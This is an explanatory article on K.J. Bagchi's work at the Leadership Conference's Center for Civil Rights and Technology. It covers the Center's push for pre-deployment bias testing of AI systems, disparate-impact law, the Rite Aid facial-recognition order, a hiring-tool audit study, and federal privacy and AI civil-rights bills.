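# K.J. Bagchi's civil-rights advocacy in US AI policy

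## Bagchi's career and how the Leadership Conference speaks on AI

Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi is an American technology policy advocate who ran the Center for Civil Rights and Technology from November 2023 into 2025. The Center is part of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and handles its work on artificial intelligence. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, and its board includes the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO. In September 2025 Bagchi returned to Chamber of Progress, the technology industry coalition he had left to run the Center.

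Bagchi worked at the Center during a long debate in Washington over algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system causes worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. Congress was considering privacy and AI bills, and Presidents Biden and Trump were setting AI policy by executive order. The Center wanted companies to check their systems for discrimination before using them on people, and Bagchi was its most senior advocate for that demand. He had also spent about two years speaking for the industry that would have to comply, so his record partly shows where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

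### Government, advocacy and industry

Bagchi grew up in Reno, Nevada, studied biopsychology at the University of California, Davis, and earned a law degree at Seattle University. Early in his career, he advised members of the Washington State Senate and served as legislative counsel to a District of Columbia councilmember and to a member of Congress, according to New America, a Washington, D.C., research institute where he later worked. *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, a League of United Latin American Citizens speaker page for a 2021 event, identifies the congressman as Mike Honda, a California Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee. According to the same page, Bagchi also held fundraising jobs ("development positions") with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the AAPI Victory Fund, and ran outreach to Asian American and Pacific Islander voters and small businesses at the Democratic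 National Committee. Neither biography gives dates for any of this.

He moved into civil-rights work at Asian Americans Advancing Justice (AAJC), where he was senior counsel for telecommunications and technology. He rebuilt the group's technology programme and pressed Congress and federal agencies for wider internet access and stronger consumer privacy. AAJC is a partner in the Leadership Conference, so Bagchi had already worked within the coalition before he joined its staff. He then became senior policy counsel at New America's Open Technology Institute, where he worked on privacy and the accountability of online platforms.

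By December 2021 Bagchi was at Chamber of Progress, a group started that March by Adam Kovacevich, a former Democratic aide who had also worked at Google. It describes itself as center-left, and technology companies support it as "corporate partners". In its self-description in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, the group says these partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them. Under that rule, a letter from the group commits the coalition but no particular company. The Washington Times (2021) reported that opponents of the big technology companies, on the left and the right, saw the coalition as a new guise for the industry's lobbying. The lack of a veto doesn't settle that complaint, since an unhappy company can presumably stop paying.

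In 2021, LULAC listed Bagchi as senior director for federal public policy there. On 16 May 2023 he signed a letter from Chamber of Progress (2023) to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee as senior director for technology policy. By 8 September he was vice president, and under that title Bagchi (2023) wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, about Schumer's forthcoming AI forum. He praised Schumer for inviting small AI companies as well as Meta, IBM and Microsoft, because lawmakers would then hear how proposed rules could stifle the small ones.

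### The Center post and when it ended

The Leadership Conference's Education Fund, the coalition's education and research arm, launched the Center one day before Bagchi wrote to Schumer. Alondra Nelson, who had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Biden, became senior adviser to Maya Wiley, the president of both organisations. On 6 November 2023 the Leadership Conference announced that Bagchi was the Center's vice president.

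The end of Bagchi's job is harder to date. The best evidence is the change in the title of his successor, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer. She signed the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter Opposing 10-year State AI Moratorium* (2025) on 20 May as the Center's senior director. She still had that title on 23 July, when the Leadership Conference (2025) issued her statement on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. She signed the Leadership Conference's (2025) letter to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September as vice president. Chamber of Progress announced Bagchi's return on 24 September.

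The post therefore changed hands between 23 July and 18 September 2025. Bagchi probably left that summer, but the signatures are also consistent with his leaving in the spring and the post staying vacant for a while.

Two sources suggest otherwise, but neither is strong evidence. The American Bazaar, in an article from no earlier than 18 April 2025 about a podcast interview with him, dated his arrival at Chamber of Progress to "early 2025". That cannot be his first period there, since he was signing the group's letters in 2023, and it is months before his second was announced. The article also contradicts itself by calling him the Center's vice president. The other source is the Leadership Conference's *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, an old staff page that seems never to have been taken down. It still gave him that title in August 2026, when Montoya-Boyer had held it for the better part of a year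 and the National Fair Housing Alliance was listing her under it as a conference speaker.

### What the Center does

Bagchi gave his fullest account of the Center in January 2024, on *Centering Tech and AI on Civil Rights*, an episode of the Leadership Conference's podcast. Asked how the Center would bring different parties together, he said he tells new interns that the three groups that shape technology policy are industry, government and civil society, and that industry and civil society spend their time pushing government to do what they want. He said he knew from working at an industry association that companies always claim to want only clear "rules of the road", but he thought they also wanted "less burden on the actual ability to be compliant or accountable".

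His May 2023 letter to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee partly supports this. Writing for Chamber of Progress, he recalled asking the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, to make companies assess the risks of their algorithms and reduce the biases they found, and he urged Congress to consider similar rules. In the same sentence he asked for "rights to cure", which give a company time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty, and "safe harbors", which protect a company from liability if it has taken certain precautions. He argued that developers would then have an incentive to look for bias. As Bagchi presented their positions, both of his employers supported a duty to look for bias. It was less clear whether they agreed on what a company should face once someone finds it.

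On the podcast he divided the Center's work into advocacy, education and research. Advocacy meant dealing with Congress and the agencies alongside the Leadership Conference's government affairs staff. Education was mostly for the coalition's own members, many of which have no one on staff who can follow technology policy. He acknowledged that the organisation had not done much research and hoped to do more, such as a study of how facial recognition affects particular communities of colour. He said the Center was separate because automated systems had spread across subjects that different teams handled, including housing, health care and criminal justice, and one group of specialists could serve all of them.

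Member organisations take part through standing groups. Bagchi mentioned a media and telecommunications task force, a "table" on civil rights, privacy and technology, and several working groups on AI. His colleague David Toomey helped lead another group on false information about elections. In April 2024 the Center added an advisory council. Axios reported that its members included Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, along with academics from six universities.

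It also holds conferences. The first large one, in February 2024, was also a launch event and drew dozens of civil-rights organisations, according to Adkins and Mills in *AI, Civil Rights, and the Future of Our Democracy*. The conferences continued after Bagchi's tenure, and Hendrix (2026) recorded a conversation at the annual convening on 12 May 2026 for *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*.

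The Center publishes its positions in several forms, and whose words they are depends on the form. Some are press statements in one person's name. On 11 September 2024, for example, the House science committee approved the Expanding AI Voices Act, a bill to fund AI research at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions. The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Tech Celebrates Advancement of Expanding AI Voices Act* (2024) gives Bagchi's own judgement in his own words. He welcomed the bill but complained that none of the nine AI bills the committee had passed that day contained civil-rights safeguards.

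A staff member signs letters sent by the Center alone, as Montoya-Boyer did in 2025. By contrast, more than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the American Association of People with Disabilities, signed the Leadership Conference's letter urging the Senate not to ban state and local AI laws, and its signature block opens with the coalition's name rather than an official's. Dozens of groups with different priorities could all accept that text, so it is good evidence of the coalition's position but poor evidence of what any one official, including Bagchi, personally thought.

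### Testimony and letters for the record

Searches of congressional records found no testimony by Bagchi for either the Center or Chamber of Progress. For a briefing on 8 March 2024, he submitted a written statement on behalf of the Leadership Conference and the Center to the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal agency that investigates civil-rights questions and reports on them to the president and Congress. The statement, *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (Bagchi, 2024), addressed the government's use of facial recognition.

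The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights drew on the briefing for its September 2024 report, *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, which examined the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. The Commission sent the report to the president and the leaders of both chambers of Congress, so anything it used from Bagchi's statement reached Congress indirectly.

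Letters for the record are easy to confuse with testimony because both appear in a hearing's published documents. Witnesses testify at a committee's invitation and then answer questions from members of both parties. Anyone may send a letter and ask the committee to include it, as Montoya-Boyer did in May and September 2025, and nobody questions the author. So far as the record shows, Bagchi made his statements on AI to members of Congress by letter and was never questioned about them at a hearing. The Leadership Conference lists his Commission statement as testimony and a Center submission to an April 2024 data privacy hearing as an advocacy letter.

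Other people from the Leadership Conference have testified to Congress. Lee (2021) spoke for it at a House hearing on police use of facial recognition (*Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology*), more than two years before Bagchi arrived. Wiley testified as the organisation's president before a House panel on the "weaponization" of the federal government (*Testimony of Maya Wiley*). Toomey said on the January 2024 podcast that she had testified to Congress twice in recent months on election disinformation. Her testimony is hers and the coalition's, even where it covers issues that Bagchi's Center also worked on.

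### The legal vocabulary

A few legal terms appear in nearly everything the Center has asked for, and they remained central after Bagchi left. On 16 July 2026, the Leadership Conference (2026) and allied groups asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing, write disparate impact liability into law and keep preemption out of any AI bill.

**Disparate impact** is a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. If a landlord's screening software rejects everyone with an old eviction filing, and so turns away far more Black applicants than white ones, the landlord may have broken the law even if nobody intended that effect. The landlord can usually defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need that a less discriminatory method would not meet. The theory matters a great deal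 for AI because software has no motives for a plaintiff to prove. In a January 2026 paper in the Leadership Conference's *Snapshot Series* of briefings for civil-rights groups, the Center argued that without disparate impact, people whom algorithms have shut out of jobs, housing or financial services would have "little to no path for recourse".

A **consequential decision** is one that affects access to something important, such as a job, a home, credit, health care or public benefits. For example, a bank makes one when it refuses a mortgage based on an automated score. In the September 2025 letter, Montoya-Boyer asked Congress to require assessments of AI systems "used in consequential decision-making". That wording limits the requirement's scope and leaves out much ordinary software, such as a streaming service's system for choosing the next song.

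**Preemption** is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress set an exclusive national standard for hiring software, a state could no longer hold employers to a stricter one. Preemption usually replaces a state rule with a federal one, but the moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years when, as Montoya-Boyer objected in her letter that May, Congress had enacted no safeguards of its own.

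## The case for testing AI systems for discrimination before use

Bagchi argued that people often cannot tell when an automated system has discriminated against them. His argument is spread across two interviews and a press statement. On the Leadership Conference's podcast in January 2024, he said that many states already used automated systems to decide who could get public benefits, and that some parts of the criminal justice system used AI to help determine sentences. People can sue over discrimination, but he noted that a civil-rights claim requires proof of actual harm, and with these tools "you don't know sometimes".

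Bagchi's best example, from a 2025 interview that The American Bazaar wrote up, was a job applicant who gets a rejection email at 3 a.m. and cannot tell whether it came from something "some system saw on your resume". The hour suggests that no person made the decision. The applicant also doesn't know how the system treated everyone else. Disparate impact only shows up across many applicants, and the employer and the software vendor hold their records.

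This argument implies that the companies that build and use the systems should look for discrimination before anyone gets hurt. Bagchi came close to saying so in May 2025, when he said that fairness and safety "cannot be afterthoughts". But hidden harm is also a reason to tell people about the systems and to monitor them in use. The case for testing beforehand also depends on the premise that a lost job or a longer sentence is hard to put right later.

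### The Rite Aid order

On the same podcast, Bagchi cited a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid to warn listeners not to watch only the big technology companies. The case also fits his argument about hidden harm.

The FTC announced its settlement with Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that from 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees acting on them followed customers, searched them and accused them in public. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it. The complaint also alleged that the company had not tested the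 system's accuracy before using it or asked its two vendors whether they had.

Bagchi described the main terms correctly. The order bars Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance. It also requires Rite Aid to have safeguards for automated systems that use biometric information to track customers or flag them as security risks, and to stop using any such system whose risks it cannot control. When Bagchi spoke, the order still needed court approval. On its case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the FTC now describes the ban as in force.

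No court ruled on the allegations, however, and Rite Aid disputed them, according to Murphy's Associated Press article *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The company said the system was a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had already ended, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid* (2023).

If the FTC's account is right, customers whom employees accused had no way of knowing that software had prompted the accusation. The settlement also came three years after the system was last used. An accuracy test in 2012 could have exposed the problem much sooner.

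### The Innovation Framework

The Center set out its safeguards in *The Innovation Framework* (2025), a voluntary guide for companies that invest in, build or use AI. Tech Brew's *A new AI development framework puts civil rights first* (2025) described it as an attempt to fill a gap in federal standards.

Bagchi had a limited part in the Framework, which Kasia Chmielinski drafted. The acknowledgments name him among six Center employees who provided "staff assistance". Frank Torres, the Center's senior policy adviser, discussed it in the Tech Policy Press podcast episode *Considering a New 'Civil Rights Approach to AI'* (2025). Bagchi promoted it in the Leadership Conference's press release, *New Framework from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology* (2025), where he urged companies to start without waiting for Congress or the White House. The release calls him vice president, so he apparently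 still held that job on 29 May 2025. Although Bagchi did not write the Framework, it is good evidence of what the Center wanted under his leadership.

Its central safeguard is pre-deployment testing. The Center wants developers to assess a system's design and deployers, the companies that use it, to assess how they plan to use it. Both should check again once the system is running, and withdraw it if they cannot reduce the harm. In one of the Framework's case studies, a health care algorithm used in managing care for 200 million Americans treated past spending as a measure of how ill patients were. Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, and they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same referrals. Researchers reduced the bias by 84% by using better indicators of health. A patient could not have found this flaw from a single referral,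 but the developer could have found it by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

Telling applicants that software had screened them would deal with the 3 a.m. email more directly. The Center's Framework affirms a right to know how companies collect and use personal data, and calls for someone at each company to be able to explain a system's inputs and outputs. But it does not say what a company should tell a rejected applicant, or when. The Rite Aid order is more specific. It requires the company to post clear notices in stores and to notify people individually when it adds them to a biometric database or acts against them because of a match.

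People who learn of a problem need a way to get it fixed. The Center recommends that they be able to challenge consequential decisions, that a human take responsibility for such decisions, and that a known person or organisation have the power to pause or withdraw the system. It also calls for "recourse" for people whom a system has harmed, but doesn't say whether that means an appeal, compensation or something else.

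The Framework's limits on data address a gap in state privacy law. On its position page, the Center counts 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, only two of which explicitly prohibit discriminatory uses of data. Under the Framework, companies would collect only the data they reasonably need for a specific purpose, delete it when they no longer need it, and train AI on private personal data only with the person's opt-in consent. These limits can make testing harder, because a company that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily check for racial bias. As one way around this problem, the Center points to Apple's digital ID feature, through which Apple asks users to volunteer demographic information and studies it only in anonymous, aggregated form.

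Independent audits are meant to address the conflict of interest a company has when it tests its own product. The Center wants companies to let outside auditors, regulators and advocates examine their systems. The AI Civil Rights Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of high-impact systems before and after deployment, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *AI Civil Rights Act*.

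### What a hiring test can show

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The second group's selection rate is about 67% of the first's. Under the **four-fifths rule**, a figure below 80% is a warning sign of "adverse impact", a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

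The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If the tool had selected 6 of 10 applicants and 4 of 10, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. For this reason Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, followed EEOC guidance and added a test of statistical significance. It divides the gap between the two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would normally produce. For 60 and 40 out of 100, with an overall selection rate of 50%, the calculation is:

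z = 0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.83

A z-score of at least 1.96 counts as significant, so this tool fails both tests. With only ten applicants in each group, the z-score would be about 0.89.

The result is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the employer meant to discriminate or broke the law. Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* explains that the employer can still defend the tool as job-related and necessary to the business. The ratio does not show whether that defence would succeed.

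The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. It was never binding law, because under Title VII, the job-discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the EEOC can issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

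That opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It leaves Title VII unchanged, and workers can still bring private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review explained in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It sent the plan to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had been reported by early December. A rejected applicant can therefore point to a ratio of 0.67 in a private lawsuit, but should not expect the EEOC to take up the case.

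### Bias in a deployed hiring tool

Bommasani and colleagues applied both tests to a real system. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games that pymetrics, a hiring-software vendor, made to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, and the model recommended applicants or advised against them.

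Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the threshold. But federal guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful racial group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and the equivalent shortfall was 29,320 applications.

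This strongly supports Bagchi's claim that discrimination can stay hidden. Applicants could not have seen the pattern, and pymetrics researchers had missed it in an earlier analysis because they pooled the results. A shared vendor can also lead many employers to reject the same applicant. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, a higher share than independent decisions would produce.

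The same evidence weakens the case for relying only on testing before use. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, and outside researchers whom it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been trained under constraints meant to avoid adverse impact. The disparities still appeared, perhaps because the applicants for a job differed from the people in the training data. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows advises employers to test tools on their own data and monitor them after deployment, which would help with this problem.

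Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race, and the researchers could not tell whom the employers finally hired or whether the models picked good workers. The data end in 2022 and cover a games-based system, so the percentages may not apply to newer tools that read résumés.

### Objections

Testing costs money, and small companies have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Bagchi himself raised the risk to small AI companies when he worked for Chamber of Progress. The EEOC made a similar argument about the annual reports that larger employers must file on the race and sex of their workers. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports because, in its view, their "marginal benefits are outweighed by the substantial burdens imposed" (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

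The Center replies that routine testing reduces the risk of lawsuits and weeds out unreliable products, but it gives no figures. The four-fifths calculation takes minutes, but collecting the demographic data, repeating the test for every job and paying an outside auditor are expensive, and a small company may well find them a burden. Bagchi also disputed what should count as innovation. "It's not innovation if it's leaving any of us behind," he said on the January 2024 podcast. That is a reason to accept some cost, but it gives legislators no way to decide how much.

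A deeper objection is that measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second could do the job. A tool that never made a mistake would select exactly those people and fail the four-fifths rule. To select 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first and accept ten unqualified people from the second. The Justice Department's worry about pressure on employers is a legal version of this problem.

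However, the Center wants companies to look for "unjustified" differences, not to equalize selection rates, and the Framework acknowledges that a disparity is not always illegal. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) judges a screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. Nobody has a perfect list of the qualified applicants, so developers use stand-ins. The pymetrics models picked out people who resembled current employees, and the health care algorithm picked out people who had cost a lot to treat. A tool can predict such a stand-in accurately and still be unfair, so a large disparity is a good reason to check what the tool is predicting.

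New York City's experience suggests that audits are also at serious risk of becoming a formality. The city's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates hiring algorithms and provides for independent bias audits. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them. They add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers, the method that hid the disparities at pymetrics. They propose measuring each position separately and considering a legal right for independent researchers to access the data. The Framework requires neither, so a company could follow it and still commission an audit that misses disparities.

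Some critics think existing law is enough, since Title VII already applies to hiring software and the FTC dealt with Rite Aid without a new AI statute. This objection is weaker now than when Bagchi recorded the podcast in January 2024. The EEOC has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Mondaq. The FTC retreated from them too in August 2026, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. It argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The FTC might still be able to bring a case like Rite Aid's over false accusations and untested software, since the main charge there was a failure to take reasonable precautions. For most other disparities, enforcement now depends on state law and private lawsuits, and a rejected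 applicant who wants to sue must first find out that a disparity exists.

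## Anti-discrimination rules in federal privacy and AI bills

Congress has not enacted any of the bills through which civil-rights groups sought a general federal ban on algorithmic discrimination. The groups first tried privacy law, because the systems that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants use personal data. A lender's software might score a borrower on payment records, and a landlord's might score a tenant on old court filings. Rules on how companies may use such records would therefore cover much of what the software does. In 2022, a privacy bill also had strong support from both parties.

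Bagchi explained the link between privacy and discrimination to a House subcommittee on 17 April 2024, in the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter for the Record* (2024). He wrote that tens of millions of people had no legal protection for their personal data, and so faced discrimination in housing, employment and credit and did not know how companies used the data. This overstates the gap, since federal law already banned discrimination in all three areas. The privacy bills would mainly have added a duty to look for discrimination and a ban covering goods and services that existing law did not cover.

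### The 2022 bill and its successor

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to passing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). Section 207, in the text published with the committee's report, would have barred companies from any use of personal data that discriminates by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in the supply of goods or services, or that "otherwise makes unavailable" equal access to them. Companies could still have used personal data to test themselves for discrimination or to attract a more diverse applicant pool.

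Under the same section, any company that knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions would have had to evaluate its design and training data before deploying it. The companies with the most data would also have had to assess their riskier algorithms every year and describe their steps to reduce harms such as disparate impact. Companies would have had to send all these reports to the FTC. Publishing a summary was optional, and the section did not require an outside auditor.

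The ban applied to goods and services, so it might not have covered hiring, although the annual assessments explicitly covered employment. The ban also didn't mention disparate impact, but a court might have interpreted it to cover that, since the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in the Fair Housing Act that way in 2015.

The House never voted on the bill, as Jain (2024), of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, later reminded the committee. Ten state attorneys general had objected that it would displace stronger state laws. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had complained that it had "major enforcement holes".

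In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, released a draft of a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The draft kept the discrimination ban and the assessments, let people opt out of having an algorithm make a consequential decision about them, and exempted small businesses. It would have let people sue over certain violations immediately, rather than after two years as in the 2022 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024).

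Bagchi's April letter was about this draft, which he called "a very positive step in the right direction". He liked that the FTC, state officials and individuals could all enforce it. But he was concerned about its preemption of state privacy laws, and he wanted tighter limits on data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data. He also asked Congress to revisit which groups the bill protected.

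On 30 May the Center held a closed meeting of advocates, litigators and researchers and described it in the Leadership Conference's *Snapshot*. By then the draft let companies choose between hiring a certified independent auditor to review their algorithms and sending their own review to a Commerce Department agency. Advocates welcomed the audits but feared that corporate pressure would get them removed.

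### How the privacy bill lost its civil-rights rules

Three weeks later, on 20 June, a new draft appeared without the discrimination ban, the assessments or the opt-out. The civil-rights and algorithm sections had taken up 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed, data privacy bill 'impossible'*. Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told the outlet that "horse trading" in Congress was the likely cause. He also said that legislators can derail a bill by putting too much in it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, said it was pleased with the removal.

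The next day, the Leadership Conference's media and telecommunications task force argued in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024) that people who lose an opportunity to discrimination get little relief from hearing that "the denial happened privately". On 25 June more than 50 organisations asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore the deleted rules. Without those rules, they wrote in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), "the bill should not advance". The signatories included two of Bagchi's former employers, AAJC and New America's Open Technology Institute, but not Bagchi personally.

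The committee cancelled the vote on 27 June. In the Leadership Conference's *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), Bagchi said that moving ahead without the safeguards "would have been an egregious mistake". He asked Congress to restore them and to add sexual orientation and gender identity, which earlier drafts had left out.

The headline on his statement gives civil-rights leaders too much credit. Republican leaders had reportedly signalled that they would not let the bill proceed whatever the committee did, according to *American Privacy Rights Act*, a mirrored Wikipedia article. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise objected to the private right of action, which was still in the draft. The coalition helped stop a bill it disliked but did not get its safeguards back. The bill expired in January 2025, and nobody had reintroduced it by February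 2026.

Bagchi also said in the statement that "we and our fellow civil rights advocates" had won the safeguards in the 2022 bill. He worked for Chamber of Progress in 2022, so "we" must mean the Leadership Conference. The remark is not evidence of what he or Chamber of Progress wanted from that bill.

### What the AI Civil Rights Act would require

On 24 September 2024, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, which dealt with algorithms directly. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored it. Bagchi led the Center at the time, but that alone does not show that he helped write the bill or campaigned for it.

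The bill would apply to anyone who develops or uses a covered algorithm commercially, with no exemption for small companies. An algorithm is covered if it plays a part in a "consequential action", which is slightly broader than a consequential decision because it includes the cost and terms of a service as well as access to it. The bill lists areas from jobs, housing and credit to policing and elections, and the FTC could add others. Software that only advises a human is also covered, so an employer could not avoid the law by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

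The bill's central rule bans discrimination, explicitly including disparate impact. It keeps the usual defence, which requires a company to prove a legitimate need and fails if a less discriminatory method would meet that need. Courts would presume that the algorithm is a single practice, so a plaintiff would not have to identify which part caused the disparity.

This ban is wider than the one in the privacy bills. It covers "opportunities" as well as goods and services, so it clearly includes hiring. It prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, as Bagchi had asked in June, and on age, limited English and source of income.

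### One tenant-screening system under the bill

The National Low Income Housing Coalition, which endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, noted in *Senator Markey Introduces "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Civil Rights Act"* (2024) that the bill could apply to tenant screening. For example, a landlord might use a vendor's software to score rental applicants from 0 to 100, based on their credit records and any past eviction filings, and reject everyone who scores below 60.

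Before selling the software, the vendor would have to consider whether it could plausibly cause harm, such as turning away more Black applicants. If so, the vendor would have to hire an independent auditor to examine the training data and the tests on different demographic groups. If the vendor had no data on applicants' race, the auditor would have to describe what it used instead. The landlord would have to take the same two steps for its own use of the software. Its auditor would ask whether the landlord needs the software and describe the screening method it replaces.

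Both companies would have to consult affected communities and certify that the software was unlikely to have a disparate impact. The landlord could not later use the scores to set security deposits unless the evaluation had covered that use or the landlord also took on the developer's duties.

An applicant who scored 55 would benefit less than the bill's supporters suggest. The landlord would have to disclose the software in a notice of no more than 500 words, but would not have to explain the score. The bill only tells the FTC to study whether companies could provide explanations. It also gives the FTC two years to write rules on when people can appeal to a human, or have a human make the decision in the first place, so the applicant might have no appeal until then.

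Once the software was in use, the landlord would have to check for harm every year. If it found any, it would have to hire an auditor, report to the FTC, publish a summary and send one to the vendor. The vendor would have to review the summaries from all its customers. Because each landlord would assess its own use of the software, this system could catch disparities like those pymetrics missed when it pooled results from many jobs.

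The weak point is the company's own preliminary check. The Lawyers' Committee says the bill requires independent audits of high-impact systems, but under the 2024 text a company needs an auditor only if this check finds that harm is plausible or has happened. A landlord that checks carelessly could find nothing and never hire an auditor. The FTC would have 18 months to specify what the checks must consider, and their rigor would depend heavily on those rules. The auditor could not have worked on the software or have a financial stake in either company, but the company under review would still choose and pay the auditor.

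If the applicant thought the software had discriminated, the FTC, the state attorney general or the applicant could sue the vendor and landlord. Before suing, the applicant would have to notify both agencies, which would have 60 days to say whether they would join the case. An arbitration clause in the rental application would not block the suit. A court could award three times the applicant's losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, so an applicant who lost $2,000 from one violation could receive $15,000. If 1,000 applicants won a class action with one violation each, the total could reach $15 million.

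### Objections and the bill's progress

Businesses would likely oppose Markey's bill largely because of those sums. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) opposed a private right of action in privacy law because it expected "abusive class action lawsuits" and harm to small businesses. It was not discussing Markey's bill, but its concern applies strongly to a law with $15,000 awards and no small-business exemption. The bill also lacks the "rights to cure" that Bagchi requested on behalf of Chamber of Progress in 2023, so a company that fixed a problem promptly could still face a lawsuit.

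Without private lawsuits, enforcement would depend on state attorneys general and the FTC, which abandoned disparate-impact cases in 2026. Giving small companies time to correct a first violation would be a more moderate change that still left rejected applicants some way to enforce the law.

Opponents also argue that such rules hold back innovation. The Lawyers' Committee replies that civil-rights laws made the housing and job markets fairer without destroying them. That is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation would destroy a market, but it doesn't address what two sets of evaluations would cost a small landlord.

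By November 2024, 80 AI experts and civil-society organisations supported the bill, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Senator Markey Celebrates 54 New Endorsements* (2024). The AI legislation database AGORA lists the 2024 version as defunct in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024).

Markey reintroduced the bill in the Senate on 2 December 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, sponsored it in the House. Bagchi had left the Center by then. Wiley spoke for the Leadership Conference at the press conference and called the bill a "historic piece of legislation", GBH News reported.

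As of June 2026, Congress.wiki (2025) listed no Senate action on the bill after its introduction. In August the Lawyers' Committee was still asking the public to call members of Congress and urge them to co-sponsor it. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Research funding, elections and the Senate roadmap

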